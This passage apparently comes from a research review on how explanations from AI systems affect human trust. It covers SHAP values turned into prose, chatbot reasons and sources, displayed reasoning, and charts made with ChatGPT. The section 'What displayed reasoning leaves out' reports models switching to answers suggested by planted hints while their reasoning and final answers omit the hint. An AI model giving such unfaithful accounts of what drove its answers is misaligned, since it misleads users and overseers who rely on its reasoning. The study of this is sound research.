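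The same participants also considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted 4.50 suggestions on average with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident. Eye tracking showed that with reasons, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the plan. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by hand. The reasons may equally have drawn attention away from evidence that a suggestion was bad. The study did not measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions.

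## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write whole paragraphs of explanation, whereas the ward managers' software gave reasons only a few words long. It can also match the reader's vocabulary, answer questions about what it wrote, and put another model's SHAP values into prose. A chatbot can give reasons for its own answer, and a *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can show those steps to the user.

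An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to the person reading it, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose a test question comes with a note that a professor favours option B. A chatbot picks B because of the note, then writes a convincing derivation of B from the facts in the question. The derivation is plausible but not faithful. Fluent text makes this problem worse, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any output.

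### SHAP values put into words

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations help readers judge a model's forecasts. The model predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week from its use in each of the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values for each forecast into up to six bullet points for a lay reader. In earlier work, automated grading had scored such texts between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

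For one week in November 2009, the model forecast that the household would use 175 kilowatt-hours. Starting from an average of 177, it added 24 for the time of year and subtracted 12 for consumption one week earlier and 14 for consumption six weeks earlier. The other inputs nearly cancelled each other out. GPT-4o reported the main contributions correctly and advised the reader to "reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25. That margin was a typical error across the test weeks, not a limit on the error in any one week, and the household used 208 kilowatt-hours, 33 more than forecast.

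The readers in this study were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instructed to act as people with little background in machine learning. No humans took part, so the results suggest how people might respond but do not show it. The readers always had the inputs and SHAP values, and the researchers compared their accuracy with and without the prose:

| What the test measured | Task | Without prose | With prose |
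|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the model's accuracy | Say which of four bands the forecast's error fell into | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Control for the mere presence of text | The same task, with some prose taken from a different week | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with the wrong week's prose) |
| Predicting the model's response | Say whether changing three inputs would raise, lower or barely change the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
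| Learning | Study five past weeks, then judge the error for a new week that had no prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Selective reliance | Recognise that a forecast was unreliable because its inputs were abnormal | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. The first two tests used the same task, yet readers given the correct prose scored 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, so gaps of a few points in this table are weak evidence of a real difference.

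For the last test, the researchers made the figures for earlier consumption abnormally low in cold seasons and abnormally high in warm ones. The SHAP values correctly showed how the model had used these false figures. The prose described the model's calculation faithfully but made the strange forecasts look ordinary, and readers who had it noticed half as many unreliable forecasts as readers without it.

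The prose did not help partly because SHAP values do not show whether a forecast is right, and putting them into words does not add that information. The scores measured only the quality of the text, so they could not reveal this.

The study also could not test whether such prose serves its main purpose, which is to replace numbers that the reader does not understand. Many practitioners in the 2020 survey could not explain the axis of a SHAP chart. A language model probably has less trouble with a list of SHAP values, so people might gain more from the prose than the study's readers did.

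Lukassen and colleagues also argue that adding prose raises confidence regardless of its content. In the second test, average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without prose, 3.95 with the correct prose and 3.90 with prose about the wrong week. The differences are small, and prose did not significantly raise confidence in the first test.

### Reasons and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that these details explain why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it. They ran an experiment with 308 American adults to test how such explanations affect reliance.

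Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave one response to each question and was right half the time. Each response gave the answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but could not search the web themselves.

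| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave the answer alone. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely.

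Chatbots are usually right more than half the time. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with only the answer. Explanations would then help more than sources, although people would do better still by copying every answer. In practice, people would probably learn to trust a more accurate chatbot more.

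Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained evidence against the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts only about half of them there. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

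Sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta, the chatbot in the experiment, gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may reflect how careful they were. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources.

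Links also seem to be less common in everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two large collections of chatbot conversations up to October 2025. Among 368,644 answers that received a relevant reply from the user, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. About a third of the detected appeals may be false positives, and the saved conversations do not always preserve the links that users saw, but these errors cannot easily explain such a large gap. When an answer mentions "research" without a link, the reader has nothing to check.

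### What displayed reasoning leaves out

The steps a reasoning model writes out look like a record of how it reached its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether these steps mention an influence planted by the experimenter. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed that answer was correct, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

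The text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these 10,276 switches. In the other 3,115, the steps shown to a reader would have left out a likely cause of the answer. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the hints, it was lowest for the claim about an earlier conversation, at 35.5%.

These rates depend on how researchers word the hints and score the text. Another scoring method raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, an earlier study found a rate of 39%, while Young found 74.8%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. But researchers found omissions in every version of the test.

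People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A final answer is shorter and may leave out many things, but leaving out the hint hides that the model followed it.

### How people read the steps

Readers also often fail to notice when an explanation leaves out an important step. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a situation, with a picture and a chain of reasoning. The researchers had damaged some chains by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69.0% of the chains with contradictions, 66.3% of those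 with invented details and only 39.4% of those with a missing step, compared with 15.5% of the undamaged chains.

In this study, a careful reader could find the gap by comparing the reasoning with the picture and description. A reader can't make such a comparison if a model leaves out the influence of a hint that someone else put in its instructions. The question about errors may also have made participants more alert than usual.

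People who agreed with the AI's verdict tended to trust the system (agreement and trust ratings had a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Confident wording such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of reporting an error by nearly 40% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed trust ratings.

Readers can also misjudge how the steps in a model's reasoning are connected. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. The deleted sentence counted as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

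In one example, a model was asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might well assume it was another sentence, which repeated the facts of the problem, but deleting that one made no difference because the original problem was still in the model's input. The test shows that people cannot tell what leads a model to its next sentence, though they may still understand which facts the final answer depends on.

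Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied whether people accept the right answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's solutions to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems, which most of them could not solve themselves. Each saw eight solutions, half of them wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups:

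| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning steps accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. This supports a milder conclusion than the paper's, which is that reasoning steps persuade people without informing them. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so all the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

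The participants' ratings show more clearly how plausible explanations differ from faithful ones. DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for them afterwards. In 83.0% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual steps. One reason may be that raw steps are tiring to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people considered R1's steps more demanding and frustrating than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

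### Charts made by asking a chatbot

A chatbot can also draw a chart and then interpret it. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in charts or data analysis use ChatGPT to explore data on either films or cars. Each participant completed three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres perform best, and wrote three to five insights per task.

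ChatGPT produced 178 charts in the 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 of them unusable and another 20 of little use, because of faults such as overlapping marks or several categories in the same colour. ChatGPT didn't identify any of these 42 charts as a problem, although it often suggested an optional improvement. It also misinterpreted its charts or made claims they could not support. It sometimes described colour coding that the chart did not have.

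Participants recorded 11 factually wrong insights, about 4% to 6% of the total. None was copied from ChatGPT, and ten came from participants' own reading of a badly designed chart, so better captions alone would probably not have prevented those ten.

Some of the most important choices were never mentioned in the conversation. Two participants asked about trends in film budgets and earnings and got line charts that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had used the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other. For example, suppose 10 films earned an average of $50 million in one year and 100 films earned an average of $20 million in a later year. The average falls, while the total rises from $500 million to $2 billion. Both charts would be accurate, but an investor would need to know whether hers showed averages or totals.

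Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 and their confidence at 3.73 on five-point scales. They tried to verify the data or the method only three times, even though several said they did not fully trust ChatGPT. When they noticed clutter in a chart, 11 of their 16 attempts to remove it failed. The study had no group using other software, so it cannot show whether novices would have done better without a chatbot, and some might not have managed to make a chart at all without one.

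### Whether people look for explanations

In a position paper, *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that researchers wrongly assume people want explanations. Using a framework from psychology, they say that people seek information if they expect it to help them act, make them feel better or improve their understanding. People can misjudge each of these effects. Someone using an AI financial planner may skip the section on risks because they expect it to upset them. Another user may keep asking why a forecast is bad, believing that understanding it will help them change it, when the outcome depends on events that neither the user nor the AI can control.

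The paper offers no new data, but the studies above partly support it. Most of Kim's participants never opened a source, and the chart novices rarely checked anything. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their relevant replies. This behaviour was concentrated in certain conversations, and in a tenth of the longer ones, users did so in about 70% or more of their replies. The records do not show how many people checked an answer elsewhere.

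Kim's results also show that people want an explanation when they aren't given one. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time. This fell to 28.2% with an explanation, and to 12.7% with both an explanation and sources. For wrong answers, the figures were only somewhat higher when Theta gave sources, and no higher when it gave an explanation alone. An explanation can therefore satisfy people's curiosity even when the answer is wrong.

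### Follow-up questions and arguments on both sides

The main advantage of a conversation over a chart should be that a confused reader can ask follow-up questions. In a smaller study before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources, a simpler explanation or reasons the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. The other three answers changed from wrong to right, but in two of those cases ChatGPT gave the right answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

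Follow-up prompts worked better when they led participants to outside evidence. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by checking sources. The conversational system by Xuan and colleagues improved understanding, but its designers had built it to tell readers what each chart could not show. An ordinary chatbot may not give that information unless asked.

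Language models can also adapt an explanation to the reader, and the study by Palod and colleagues suggests why this could matter. Among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, those who saw arguments for and against the answer judged 64.0% of solutions correctly, compared with 47.4% for those who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the answer, those who saw the arguments judged 61.5% correctly, compared with 80.0% for those who saw only the answer. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that objections would help an uncertain reader more than one who already knows the answer.

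An ordinary chatbot explanation argues only for the chatbot's answer. Giving readers arguments on both sides makes up for this weakness. The arguments can help even if they aren't faithful to the model's reasoning, because the reader is judging the answer rather than the model. A doctor could use a good argument against a diagnosis even if it played no part in the model's calculation. But someone auditing a lending model for bias needs a faithful account of what influenced its decisions, not just a plausible argument.

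Some designs ask users to look for weak points in an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan before the AI carried out a writing task. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Users rated a prompt to consider "what if" questions as more helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to which design worked better, as in the meal-planning experiment.
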